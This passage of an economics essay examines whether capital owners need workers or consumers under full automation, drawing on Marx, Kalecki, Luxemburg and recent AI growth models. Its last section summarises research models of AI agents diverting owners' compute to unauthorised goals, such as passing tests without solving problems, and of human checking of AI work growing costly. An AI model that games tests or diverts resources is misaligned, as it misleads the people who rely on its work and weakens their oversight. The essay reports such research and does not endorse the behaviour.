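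The claim about workers' resistance begins with Marx's account of factory machinery. *Capital Volume One* calls machinery "the most powerful weapon for repressing strikes". Marx's strongest evidence came from an employer, James Nasmyth, inventor of the steam hammer, who told a royal commission that he had introduced self-acting machine tools because of the long engineers' strikes of 1851. Boys could tend these tools, so Nasmyth cut the number of grown men he employed from 1,500 to 750. He said that his profits had increased considerably.

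Marx also quoted Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for the factory system, who wrote that when capital enlists science "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility". Ure had in mind inventions such as the self-acting mule, a spinning machine. Marx added that one could write a whole history of inventions made since 1830 for the sole purpose of arming capital against workers' revolts. "Sole purpose" is probably too strong, because machines that halve the number of skilled men also save money, and a firm might well have bought them in a year without strikes. Ure was also writing to persuade. Nasmyth's testimony is better evidence because he gave the strikes as his reason for adopting machines, though he was only one employer.

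Strikes can win concessions, and they can also give employers a reason to reduce their dependence on the strikers. Nasmyth's skilled men could disrupt his works in 1851 because he could not easily replace them, and he responded by buying machines that made them replaceable. He still needed 750 men and many boys, so he depended on labour less, and on different people. Under full automation, employers would have no workers left to depend on.

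### From reserve army to surplus population

Economists of Marx's time argued that machinery frees enough capital to re-employ the workers it displaces. Marx tested this claim with the example of a carpet factory that employs 100 workers at £30 a year each. The owner dismisses 50 of them and spends the £1,500 he saves on a machine. This frees no capital, because the money is now in the machine. Even if the machine costs only £1,000, the remaining £500 would hire about 16 of the 50, and fewer in practice, since some of it has to buy wool.

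Displaced workers crowd into whatever trades will take them and push down wages there. Marx called them the industrial reserve army, or relative surplus population. They are surplus only relative to the number of workers capital can profitably employ, even if there is plenty of food for them. They are still useful to capital because they hold down wages and give employers people to hire when business picks up.

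Marx also thought that jobs would usually return if capital grew fast enough. In his example, a business with £500 a week spends £300 of it on 300 workers. Machinery then cuts the wage share to a fifth, and 200 workers lose their jobs. If the business grows to £1,500 it employs 300 people again, and at £2,000 it employs 400. Kosar relies on this part of Marx's theory when he argues that automation and the growth of the working class go together, because automation in some sectors and countries makes labour-intensive work necessary in others. He cites Aaron Benanav, who examined several countries and found that unemployment rises in crises and later returns to its earlier level, as people who lose industrial jobs move into poorly paid service work.

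The growth required in Marx's example becomes enormous, though, when wages are a very small share of the outlay. If wages are 1% of the outlay, the business has to spend £30,000 a week, sixty times its original outlay, before it employs 300 people. If wages are zero, it employs no one, however much it grows. The pattern Kosar describes requires other work that machines cannot yet do, or cannot do as cheaply as people.

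Unemployed people with no prospect of being hired are no longer a reserve of labour but a surplus. Dyer-Witheford expects this to come slowly, with people at first doing insecure, deskilled jobs at the edges of automated production. He told Justie that the problem is less joblessness than powerlessness, "a labor force without force". He compares the process to a centuries-long reversal of the one by which early capitalism drove people off the land and into factories. Renaud and Cockshott fear that a state would come to treat such people as dispensable, and point to what followed in Europe when one did. Many states, however, pay pensions to people whose labour they do not need.

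### Deskilling and consent

Automation can weaken workers long before it replaces them. Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, made this case in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), arguing that managers systematically separate the planning of work from the doing of it. Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" gave them the method, which was to study how skilled workers do a job, move that knowledge into an office, and send back detailed instructions. A machinist who used to read a drawing and decide how to cut the metal ends up loading parts into a machine that follows a program written in the office. The firm still needs someone to load the machine, but it can replace the machinist within a week.

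Braverman wrote mostly about what managers were trying to do, which leaves open how far they succeeded. The sociologist Michael Burawoy spent ten months in the mid-1970s as a machine operator in an engine plant near Chicago. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) he asked why his fellow workers worked as hard as they did. He attributed much of their effort to a game they called "making out", in which they tried to beat the quota on each job to earn a bonus. They rarely reported more than 140% of the quota, because they feared management would raise it. The game passed the time and earned them respect, and by playing it they went along with the rules. Another sociologist, Donald Roy, had worked in the same shop thirty years earlier, and Burawoy found that supervisors relied less on coercion than they had in Roy's time.

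So even in a deskilled job, managers needed workers' willing effort, which, as Wright points out, a labour contract cannot secure. But workers gained fairly little from this need for consent: bonuses, some leeway on the shop floor, and procedures for grievances and promotion that made the employer's rules look fair. Burawoy also studied a single unionised plant, where the firm could not easily sack people for being slow. If a machine loads the parts as well, management no longer needs the workers' consent.

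### What the restraint depends on

If the strict form of the profit claim is true and only people can create value, owners as a group need workers for as long as they want profits, but they may not keep them. A shirt-maker who replaces his staff while his rivals still pay wages sells at the same price as they do and keeps the difference as extra profit. Marx described the "extraordinary profits" made when machinery first takes over a trade. In Song's model, too, firms compare the cost of AI with the wage and ignore the average profit rate, so they keep automating as that rate falls towards zero. Owners would discover their need for workers through a slump, after most workers had already lost their jobs.

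Owners might act together to prevent this, or governments might act for them. Song recommends phasing in AI and subsidising wages, partly to keep surplus value flowing. But in this theory profit requires unpaid hours, and a longer working day can supply them just as well as a happier workforce can. The strict theory would therefore give owners a reason to keep employing people, but it would not ensure that the work was decent.

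If profit is a physical surplus, or if machines can count as labour, owners lose nothing by doing without people. This is the more convincing account of whether automated firms could make money, because profits collapse only if we assume that part of the capital keeps a value that full automation would remove. The claim that profit depends on human workers is therefore poor protection. It may well be false, and if it is true, the protection comes too late and covers the wrong thing.

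The resistance claim does not depend on this theory. Nurses in a public hospital produce no surplus value in Marx's sense, since nobody sells their work for a profit, yet operating theatres close when they walk out. A cleaner employed by a contractor in a port's offices produces surplus value but has almost no workplace bargaining power.

Workers' structural power can also disappear well before the last job does. In the third row of the table, a firm spends £99 on machines for every £1 of wages. The firm has to listen to the people who earn that pound if they keep the power supply running and nobody else knows how, but not if they sweep the floor.

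## Whether capital can accumulate without mass consumption

The owner whose 100 machines built 120 new ones made a surplus without employing anyone, but he kept the machines for himself. Most firms have to sell what they make, and wage earners buy a large part of it. If automation ended wages, firms might produce very cheaply but find nobody to buy the product. Economists began arguing about this in the early nineteenth century, mainly because they wanted to know whether capitalism could last.

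### Poor workers, poor customers

Jean Charles Léonard de Sismondi, a Swiss economist, worried that employers who held down wages or replaced workers with machines were ruining their own market. A weaver on half pay buys less cloth. If every employer cuts pay, output grows while the customers get poorer, and goods pile up unsold. To mock economists who cared only about total output, Sismondi imagined the king of England alone on his island, turning a crank that made automata do all the country's work.

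According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the orthodox reply was that saving is also a form of spending. People lend what they don't consume, and borrowers invest it in machinery. On this view, lower wages reduce sales of shirts but increase sales of looms, so total sales stay the same.

Marx divided production into Department I, which makes means of production such as ovens and coal, and Department II, which makes means of consumption such as bread. Each buys from the other, since bakers need ovens and oven-makers buy bread. Marx worked out the proportions in which both could grow while selling all their output. Yet he also wrote in *Capital Vol. III* that producing a surplus and selling it are separate problems, and that society's limited consuming power restricts sales. His followers spent decades disputing how these two arguments fit together.

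### One worker and a colossus of machines

Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky (1865–1919), a Russian economist who admired Marx but rejected much of his theory, thought consumption did not limit capital accumulation. *Tugan-Baranovsky on Marx and on Ethical Socialism* (Burlamaqui, 2025) traces this to his view that machines and workers contribute to profit in the same way. He thought they also create demand in the same way. A worker needs meat and a machine needs coal and oil, so in his view replacing workers with machines changes what firms can sell but not how much.

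Suppose a year's output is worth 100, with 60 in machines and 40 in consumer goods. Workers earn 40 and spend it all on consumer goods. Owners receive the other 60 and spend it on machines. Employers then replace some workers, and total wages fall by 15. Shops lose 15 in sales, but owners have 15 more. If owners invest it, they buy 75 worth of machines and workers buy 25 worth of consumer goods, so total spending is still 100. Factories that made the consumer goods workers no longer buy have to switch to making machines.

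With more machines, the economy can produce more the next year. If output rises to 110 and wages fall again, to 22, owners can buy machines worth 88. Total demand has grown by a tenth while consumption has shrunk. Tugan-Baranovsky knew that this contradicted common sense but maintained that demand was "in a sense independent of the total volume of social consumption".

He took the idea to its extreme in a passage that Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, quotes at length to ridicule it. In it, machines replace every worker except one, who "would keep the entire colossus of machines in motion". The working class disappears, and the owners buy everything that this worker and the machines produce. If the owners would rather accumulate than consume, the output of luxuries shrinks too. Mines then produce coal and iron to produce more coal and iron, until the minerals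 run out.

Tugan-Baranovsky blamed crises on firms that expanded out of proportion to one another, such as when there were too many ironworks for the available coal. By this account, planners who knew every order and could move labour and capital freely would avoid such crises, however little people consumed. As evidence, he pointed out that mining and other industries producing means of production were growing faster than consumer goods industries in every industrial country. That trend fits his theory, but it also fits an economy that uses the additional machines to make more consumer goods.

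### What the machines are for

In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), Rosa Luxemburg, a leader of the left wing of German socialism, did not dispute Tugan-Baranovsky's sums but complained that his whole proof was Marx's diagram of the departments with different figures in it. Such a diagram can run for ever, she wrote, as long as "ink and paper do not run out". In the example, demand stays at 100 if the owners invest the extra 15, but the arithmetic doesn't show why they would. She also argued that machine-making grows faster than other work wherever productivity rises, and would grow faster still under socialism, so Tugan-Baranovsky couldn't use its growth as evidence that capitalism no longer depends on consumption.

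Luxemburg went further and denied that a purely capitalist economy could keep growing. Workers can spend only their wages, and it makes little sense for owners as a class to build more factories when nobody will need the output. She concluded that capital needs buyers outside capitalism, such as peasants, poorer countries and governments. On this theory, full automation would be a disaster for owners, because people who lost their wages would not become new customers without some other income.

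Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik, objected that Luxemburg had turned an occasional crisis into a permanent impossibility. Kalecki (1968), in *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics*, found a more specific mistake: she treats investment as a decision by the whole capitalist class, which holds back because it sees no final market. But firms decide separately, and a mill owner with a full order book will buy looms without asking where the economy is heading. Kalecki still thought her scepticism valuable, because steady growth is not guaranteed. Bellofiore (2022), in *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki*, argues that her subject was really too little investment rather than too little consumption, which would bring her close to Kalecki's view.

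Other Marxists answered Tugan-Baranovsky by asking what all the machines were for. Karl Kautsky, whom Luxemburg quotes, pointed out that hundreds of firms may contribute to a single shirt, including makers of the rails and steam engines that carry the cotton to port. A country that specialises in rails may seem to produce only for the sake of production, because people elsewhere make and wear the shirts.

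Bukharin argued that if coal and iron serve only to produce more coal and iron, production has no connection with human life, and the one remaining worker might as well do nothing. If they also go into looms and breweries, he argued, cloth and beer eventually flood the shops, and the whole chain collapses for lack of customers. He added that mechanisation creates new workers, who also buy goods, because somebody has to dig the extra coal for the machines. Full automation would defeat that last argument, because machines would dig the coal too.

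The rest of the dilemma need not trouble owners who want accumulation for its own sake. Someone who wants a bigger mine pays for steel just as a brewer does, and the money is worth the same to the steelmaker. Bukharin's ceiling-spitting comparison shows that such an economy would be pointless for most people, but not that it would break down. Kautsky's shirt example describes why firms bought rails in his day, but a chain of production doesn't have to end in a shirt and could end in a yacht or more robots.

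Bukharin came close to conceding this. He imagined a "state capitalism" in which all the owners belong to a single trust and plan production together. They could keep the masses poor and still have no crises, because they would know in advance what everyone would buy. If they made too many consumer goods for the workers, they could hand out the surplus like fodder or destroy it. He thought growth would be slower without competition to drive it. The arrangement depends on coordination, which might be easier for a small group that owned all the machines than for thousands of rival firms.

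Luxemburg's point about the diagram still holds for separate firms. Most firms buy machines because they expect to sell what the machines make, and each relies on others to keep buying. If robot-makers sell only to other robot-makers, they all stay busy as long as they all keep expanding. But if a few lose confidence and stop ordering, the rest lose sales, and there is no household spending on food and rent to limit the decline.

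### Profits without wages

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki and John Maynard Keynes independently noticed a flaw in the orthodox view of saving. Kalecki worked out the role of owners' spending precisely. His 1968 paper derives that role from Marx's departments, dividing consumer goods into those for owners and those for workers. It assumes that workers spend everything they earn, that no goods pile up unsold, and that there is no government or foreign trade. Each department includes the raw materials it uses.

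Take the same output of 100, with 40 going to workers, but let the owners spend 10 of their 60 on luxuries:

| Department | Output | Wages | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment goods | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Owners' consumer goods | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Workers' consumer goods | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Firms making goods for workers pay 16 in wages, and their own staff can buy back 16 of the goods. That leaves goods worth 24, which are these firms' profit if they can sell them. The only possible buyers are workers in the other two departments, whose wages come to 20 + 4 = 24. So the profits on workers' goods equal the wages paid in the other two departments. Add the profits of those two departments (30 + 6) to both sides. Total profits, on one side, then equal all the wages and profits of the other two departments, on the other, which is the value of their output:

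profits = investment + owners' consumption = 50 + 10 = 60

Kalecki argued that owners' spending determines their profits, though the equation alone doesn't show which determines the other. Owners can decide how much to invest and consume next year, but not how much they will sell. This year's investment also results largely from earlier decisions, because factories take time to build.

Suppose output is 100 and employers cut wages from 40% of output to 25%, while owners keep spending 60. Profits would rise to 75 if output stayed at 100, but workers now have only 25 to spend, so total spending falls to 85. Firms with unsold goods cut production, which reduces total wages and then sales again. The decline stops when output is 80, wages are 20 and profits are 60. Workers have lost half their income, and employers as a group have gained nothing, which is the collective action problem that Wright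 described. A similar problem appears in recent models of automation.

If the owners instead spend 75, output stays at 100 and profits rise to 75, as Tugan-Baranovsky expected. If wages were zero and owners spent 60, output and profits would both be 60. Aggregate profits therefore don't depend on wages. This weakens the case that owners will keep the public prosperous because they need customers, since owners can do the necessary spending themselves.

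Workers can still hurt owners by not spending their wages. If the workers in the table saved 10 of their 40, goods worth 10 would go unsold, and profits would fall by 10 unless owners spent more. This power would shrink along with wages.

### Investment and expected sales

The equation takes owners' spending as given, but owners with idle factories may not want more of them. When output falls from 100 to 80, the machines that made the other 20 remain. Their owner would probably cancel his next order for machines, and profits would then fall as well.

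Kalecki considered an economy growing steadily. Say it has capital worth 1,000, of which 50 wears out each year, and owners invest 80, so capital grows by 3% a year. Then they become more cautious and aim for 1% growth, which means investing 60. If their consumption moves in proportion to profits, output drops by a quarter, and a quarter of the equipment in use falls idle. With that much equipment idle, owners are unlikely to settle for 1%, so they cut investment again. Many economists assumed that investment would recover and fluctuate around its old path. Kalecki saw no reason why it couldn't settle at 50, just enough to replace what wears out, with no growth.

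Kalecki thought investment could continue without consumers driving it, mainly because of technical progress. In an essay on long-run growth, Kalecki (1971) reasoned that the first firms to use an invention earn more than average, so a stream of inventions keeps prompting new investment even though each advantage disappears once other firms catch up. AI fits this description well, and spending on data centres has lately been adding to American growth.

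The same essay suggests that a falling labour share makes it harder to keep machines busy. Kalecki calculated a ceiling on how fully an economy can use its equipment over the long run. The ceiling rises with the maximum growth rate of investment and falls as profits take a larger share of income. In his illustration, investment can grow by at most 5% a year, and raising the profit share from 45% to 50% lowers the ceiling by nearly a fifth. At a profit share of 100%, the formula gives a ceiling less than a quarter as high, and investment would have to grow by about 22% a year to restore it. This extends the formula well beyond the economies he was describing, because it assumes that machines could produce no more than before and that owners would spend as freely as before. Still, it shows how heavily an economy without wages might depend on very rapid growth.

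Governments can supply the missing demand. If a government borrows 10 and spends it on tanks, the tank-makers sell 10 more and nobody else has to buy less. Kalecki thought government orders, especially for armaments, had become a more important outside market than in Luxemburg's time. Taxing owners to pay for the orders also raises demand, but taxing workers does not, because they then buy less. Spending on pensions would support demand just as well as spending on tanks, so the need for buyers doesn't determine whether ordinary people get the money.

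### Higher profits or discipline

In *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943), Kalecki argued that a government could end mass unemployment by borrowing and spending, and that profits would rise as a result. He asked why big business had nevertheless opposed such spending during the depression of the 1930s in the United States, in France and in Germany before Hitler.

Part of his explanation is that owners have some control over governments when employment depends on private investment. Ministers have to avoid anything that might shake business confidence, since a loss of confidence brings a slump. Owners can in effect withhold investment much as workers can withhold labour. A government that knows how to create jobs by its own spending has to worry less about confidence.

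Business leaders also disliked what the money would buy. They worried that public investment might lead to nationalised railways or power companies. They opposed subsidies for ordinary people's consumption even more strongly, which Kalecki attributed to a moral principle that people must earn their bread in sweat, "unless you happen to have private means".

Kalecki's best-known argument is that if jobs were always plentiful, the threat of dismissal would lose its force and workers would strike more readily for better pay and conditions. He thought higher wages would mostly push up prices and leave profits intact, so employers would still be better off financially under full employment. But he wrote that they would object because they valued "discipline in the factories" and "political stability" more than profits. In the terms used earlier, lasting full employment weakens mute compulsion,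 and employers may be willing to give up substantial profits to keep it.

Kalecki inferred these motives from how businesses behaved, and employers who sincerely feared inflation or public debt would have behaved in much the same way. His strongest evidence was Nazi Germany, where big business accepted government spending after the regime had crushed the unions. But the regime also spent the money on arms and ruled out any change of government, so we can't be sure that discipline over workers was the reason business accepted the spending.

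Michał Kalecki predicted a "political business cycle", in which governments spend their way out of slumps and then cut back under pressure from business once jobs are plentiful. The United States cut its deficit sharply in 1937, and a slump followed. This supports his view of what such cuts do, but it is much weaker evidence that business pressure causes them. Many Western countries then came close to full employment in the 1950s and 1960s, so business resistance did not prevent it everywhere.

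If Kalecki is even partly right, owners' need for customers is a weak protection for the public, because owners may give up higher sales to keep workers from becoming more confident. Full automation would remove this reason to oppose giving people money to spend, since there would be no workforce left to discipline. But owners could still punish an unwelcome policy by investing less, and if nobody earned wages, investment would make up a larger part of total demand than it does now. A government that wanted to ignore the threat would have to be ready to replace the lost investment with its own spending.

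## Growth models of full automation and what they imply for owners

Growth economists usually assume that firms sell everything they make, and they model how the income divides between workers and owners of machines. The split depends mostly on how well machines can substitute for workers. When machines were poor substitutes, adding more of them raised wages and lowered the return on each machine. Full automation would end this pattern. Owners would then compete mainly with one another, and they might not keep control of what they own.

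### How more machines made workers dearer

Many of these models use the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets capital's weight. The exponent ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. At ρ = 1 machines can replace workers at a constant rate, however many there already are. At very negative values the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. In a competitive market each input earns what its last unit adds to output, which gives capital this share of income:

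aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]

Set a at 1/3 and start with one unit each of capital and labour. Owners get a third of the income whatever ρ is. Then let them accumulate until they have 100 units of capital and still only one unit of labour to work with:

| | Output | Wages | Owners' income | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1, any ρ | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 33% |
| K = 100, ρ = 0.5 | 16 | 2.667 | 13.333 | 83% |
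| K = 100, ρ = −1 | 1.493 | 1.485 | 0.007 | 0.5% |

With ρ = 0.5 capital and labour are substitutes, and owners take most of the gain. With ρ = −1 they are complements. Owners now have a hundred times as many machines and about a forty-fifth of their old income, because there are too few workers to make use of the extra machines. The wage has more than doubled without a strike or any generosity from owners. (It rises even further in the substitutes case, since output grows sixteenfold. A falling labour share does not by itself mean falling pay.)

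*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, compares the case where capital and labor are complements to a desert where a few people own all the oases. The owners can charge a great deal for water. If they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price falls faster than the quantity grows, and the benefit goes to everyone else.

The essay is a reply to the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. This widens the income gap only if capital and labour are substitutes. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past because capital and labour were then complements. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. They also argue that if capital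 did replace labour easily, accumulation could sustain growth on its own, and each advance in technology could raise the growth rate permanently. The leading economies have instead grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

But the correction may have been fairly weak. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates the American elasticity of substitution at 0.92, or a ρ of about −0.09. Values of the elasticity below 1 mean that capital and labor are complements. With this ρ, a hundredfold increase in capital in the example above would lower the owners' share from 33% to 25%, but their total income would nearly triple. Accumulation is self-defeating at ρ = −1, but on this estimate the need for workers only slowed the owners' gains, while giving workers a growing income.

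### Wages that collapse before the last job goes

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024) models what happens when machines learn new tasks, rather than simply becoming more numerous. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means machines that can do every task people can do. The paper ranks tasks by complexity, and machines automate the simpler ones first. If human work has no upper limit of complexity and automation advances slowly enough, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, wages eventually collapse, possibly before every task is automated.

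A small example shows why. An economy has one unit of labour (L = 1) and nine units of machinery (K = 9). A machine does as much as a worker in any task it can do. Output requires every task, with ρ = −1. If machines can do a share β of the tasks, output is 1/[β²/K + (1 − β)²/L] as long as workers are scarcer than machines.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
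| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

At first, automation lets workers concentrate on the tasks that limit output, and their pay rises. Once 90% of tasks are automated, there are so many workers for the remaining tasks that another worker is worth no more than another machine, and automating the last tenth makes no difference to pay. More machinery delays the fall in pay. With 99 units instead of nine, the wage at 90% automation would be about 30. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds a similar path when tasks are complements, with wages rising until confining workers to ever fewer tasks fully offsets the gain.

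The wage in the table is the output that one more worker adds, which understates how much output workers could withhold together. At 90% automation, machines can't do the remaining tenth of the tasks, and output needs every task, so a general strike would still stop production. At 100%, a strike would cut output from 10 to 9. Workers can therefore keep their structural power after their pay has fallen, provided they are organised enough to use it. Growth models leave this out because they assume that workers don't bargain and simply take the going wage.

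Nearer-term models fall in the upper rows. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the years to 2030, as AI takes over more cognitive work and displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations. In its most modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. The paper also includes a "substantial" and an "extreme" scenario.

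### Can a smaller share mean better pay?

Between the first and third rows of the table, the labour share falls from 100% to 62% while the wage more than quadruples. Autor and Kausik argue that rich countries are in a similar position now. The wage equals the labour share times output per worker. A fall in the labour share lowers the wage directly, but if better technology caused the fall, output also rises. They prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker.

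In the simplest production function, output per worker is k^(1−λ), where k is capital per worker and λ is the labour share. If k is 10, the wage is 1.51 at a labour share of 60%, 1.60 at 43% and 0.79 at 10%. Automation therefore raises the wage until the labour share falls to about 43%, and lowers it after that. Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve industrial countries they examine, and that the decline in the labour share accounts for about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

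The estimate depends on the units used for capital, which is a serious weakness. The American result corresponds to roughly 200 dollars of capital per hour worked, and the formula uses the logarithm of that number, which is positive. If the same capital is written as 0.2 thousand dollars, the logarithm is negative. This reverses the sign of the main term, so a falling labour share now appears bad for wages. Choosing the unit amounts to assuming how much more productive the automated methods are, and there is no economic reason to choose the dollar. The theorem still holds, but it can't show whether today's workers would gain from a smaller labour share.

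The result also requires competition. If the labour share falls because firms have gained market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall with it. They add that even if average pay rises, wealth can become more concentrated and democratic government can come under threat if workers own little of the capital. They cite Norway, which puts its oil profits into a public fund, as an example of how to avoid this.

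### What a worker is worth when nobody needs one

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which either a person or computers can do a piece of work, and computers need a certain amount of compute (computing power) to do it. AGI means that this amount is finite for every kind of work, though it may be large. Compute then grows without limit.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing. His likely examples include energy, food, logistics, science, policing and national security. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or judging court cases, can stay at a fixed amount without holding growth back. Machines end up doing all bottleneck work, with or without people, while people may keep some supplementary work. A country could, for example, have human judges and automated police.

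If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes a simple sum:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Before AGI, extra computers raised the value of human work by giving it more to work with. After AGI, the contributions of people and computers simply add up, so output is A(Q + H), where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate everything people do, and A is what a unit of compute produces. Say replicating an architect's year of work would take compute that could otherwise produce 40,000 euros' worth of goods. No client will pay her more than that, and clients will compete to hire her for anything less, so she earns 40,000 euros. If compute then grows a thousandfold, output grows with it, but her pay doesn't change. People in supplementary work earn less than it would cost to automate their work, since otherwise firms would automate it.

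So the labour share is at most H/(Q + H), which goes to zero. By the estimates Restrepo cites, this is a long way off. A human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and the world's computers perform about 10^21. If an AGI needed as much computation as a brain, today's computers could therefore do the work of 1,000 to 100,000 people. In the long run he allows for 10^54 operations, and eight billion people would then account for less than one part in 10^26 of the total.

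Restrepo proves that total wages in this model never fall below their pre-AGI level. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce in the old way and earn more. In an efficient economy nobody can gain by such a move, so wages must already be at least as high as they would be in the zone.

The guarantee only compares workers' wages with those in an economy that has no compute, so it allows wages to fall a long way from a peak. In the small economy in the table, which satisfies the guarantee, the wage starts at 1, climbs to 4.3 and falls back to 1. The guarantee covers workers only as a group, so people whose skills were the last to be automated can suddenly lose a large wage premium. It also assumes that algorithms eventually stop improving. If the compute needed to do the architect's job kept shrinking forever, her pay would too.

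The zone would need land and energy too, and it would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo concedes this but replies that AGI would increase the supply of both and that wages and rents combined would still rise, which is some reassurance to landowners but not much to their tenants.

How fast this happens depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate as more becomes available, and total wages rise throughout. If algorithms are the limit, each breakthrough displaces workers immediately and wages fluctuate. In both cases people keep earning but lose their leverage. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half the workforce stayed at home today, but that after AGI "we would not be missed".

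### Who would own the machines

Once nearly all income comes from capital, income is about as unequal as the ownership of capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, the US coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest national coefficient for income on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Many Americans who own assets own a modest house, which isn't useful in automated production.

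Under full automation, poor countries could no longer catch up by importing equipment and employing underused workers to use it. If machines need no workers, investors have little reason to favor countries with more people. Each country's income would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that one should derive a labour share of zero from the supply of and demand for capital rather than assume it. The point has some force even when capital and labour are substitutes. In the first example, with ρ = 0.5, the yearly return on capital falls towards 11% as capital grows. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, that leaves about 1%. Owners who stop adding to their capital once it earns less than 3% after wear would stop at about 138 units, and workers would keep about 15% of the income. For the labour share to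 vanish, capital must keep earning enough to make people save, however much of it there is. Machines that build machines quickly and without human help would meet that condition, but machines that merely replace most workers might not.

### Two owners

Anna and Ben each own a million euros' worth of automated firms, which earn 10% a year. Anna spends 5% of her wealth each year and Ben spends 1%, so her fortune grows by 5% a year and his by 9%. After 50 years she has 11.5 million euros and he has 74.4 million, which leaves her with about 13% of their joint wealth. After a century she has about 2%. From year 44 on, Ben also spends more than she does, though he still reinvests 90% of his returns.

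In an economy that needed workers, Ben's saving would have lowered his own returns and raised wages. In this fully automated one, his returns do not fall as he saves. A third fund of a million euros that pays out nothing to anyone would grow to 117 million in 50 years, or 58% of the three fortunes together. Over time, owners who consume very little come to own nearly everything, and an owner with no human wants, like this fund, gains the largest share.

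This pressure is gentler than the competition Mau describes, because Anna keeps her firms and grows richer. Her loss is only relative, but it matters when outcomes depend on relative shares, as in a shareholder vote or a land auction.

Trammell and Patel add a rule about risk. Suppose a yearly bet either doubles the stake or halves it, with equal chances. If a person bets everything each time, her wealth doesn't grow in the long run, because a doubling and a halving cancel out. If she bets half of her wealth each time, she gains 50% or loses 25%, and her wealth grows by about 6% a year on average. The Kelly rule is to bet the share that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which here is half. If everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, people who roughly follow this rule will eventually own almost everything.

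The danger to a fortune managed like this is that an heir may spend it. Trammell and Patel therefore expect wealth to become concentrated among people who start rich, save patiently, take the right risks and can commit their descendants to do the same. They expect more family trusts that pay out slowly, and more charitable foundations. American foundations must spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but they can still grow quickly if their assets earn many times that.

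So the owners most likely to end up richest are those who have given up the freedom to do anything with their wealth except increase it. A great-grandchild named in a trust with this restriction would be among the richest people on earth but might be unable to sell a single robot, because a dead ancestor's trust deed would govern how the machines are used.

### Handing the capital over to agents

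In the Anna and Ben example the machines do what their owners want, and Trammell and Patel assume much the same when they write that AI advisers will do the investing. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, drops this assumption. In his model a firm's owner gives computing capacity to an AI agent, which splits it between useful work and an unauthorised task. The agent values the firm's profit, but it also values a score from the unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem it was meant to check. The owner knows this but can't enforce how the agent uses the capacity.

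Prices limit diversion to some extent. If agents across the economy divert a lot of compute, firms have less use for workers, wages fall, and useful compute becomes more profitable. An agent that cares about profit then diverts less. But diversion also raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm. Because that loss would reduce profits without affecting the agent's score, the risk makes diversion relatively more attractive. The economy can end up with a lot of diversion or a little. Pinter asked leading AI systems for plausible values for the model, and their answers imply little diversion. This result is almost worthless as evidence about AI systems, and he offers it only as an exploratory exercise.

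The wage brake depends on people still working. If machines do everything and doubling compute doubles output, a unit of useful compute earns the same no matter how much the agents managing owners' capital divert, so prices no longer discourage the agents from diverting more. The same constant returns would let owners accumulate capital without limit.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, look at the owner's other means of control, which is checking the work. They argue that the cost of automating a task keeps falling as compute grows, while the cost of having a person verify the result does not. In the short form of their model, verifying a task costs

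wage × time until mistakes show up ÷ human experience

People gain experience by doing the work or practising it in simulations, and they lose it as it goes out of date. If a tenth of it fades each year, the experience of someone who spends half her time on the work levels off at 5 units. If automation cuts that to a tenth of her time, her experience levels off at 1 unit, and checking the machines' work becomes five times as expensive. The remaining experts add to the problem when they correct the machines, because their corrections are training data for the next version.

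Firms will deploy agents they can't check if that is profitable, and others bear part of the risk. Catalini and colleagues write the resulting leak as

X = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × amount of agent labour

where alignment runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely agents follow human intent. The leak comes out of the same pot as everything else: new capital equals output minus human consumption, minus wear, minus X. Say output is 100, people consume 60 and 20 wears out. With 50 units of agent labour, 60% of it verified and alignment at 0.8, the leak is 4 and capital grows by 16. Now triple output and consumption, raise agent labour to 500, and let the verified share fall to 20% and alignment to 0.7. The leak is 120, and capital shrinks by 20 in a year of record output.

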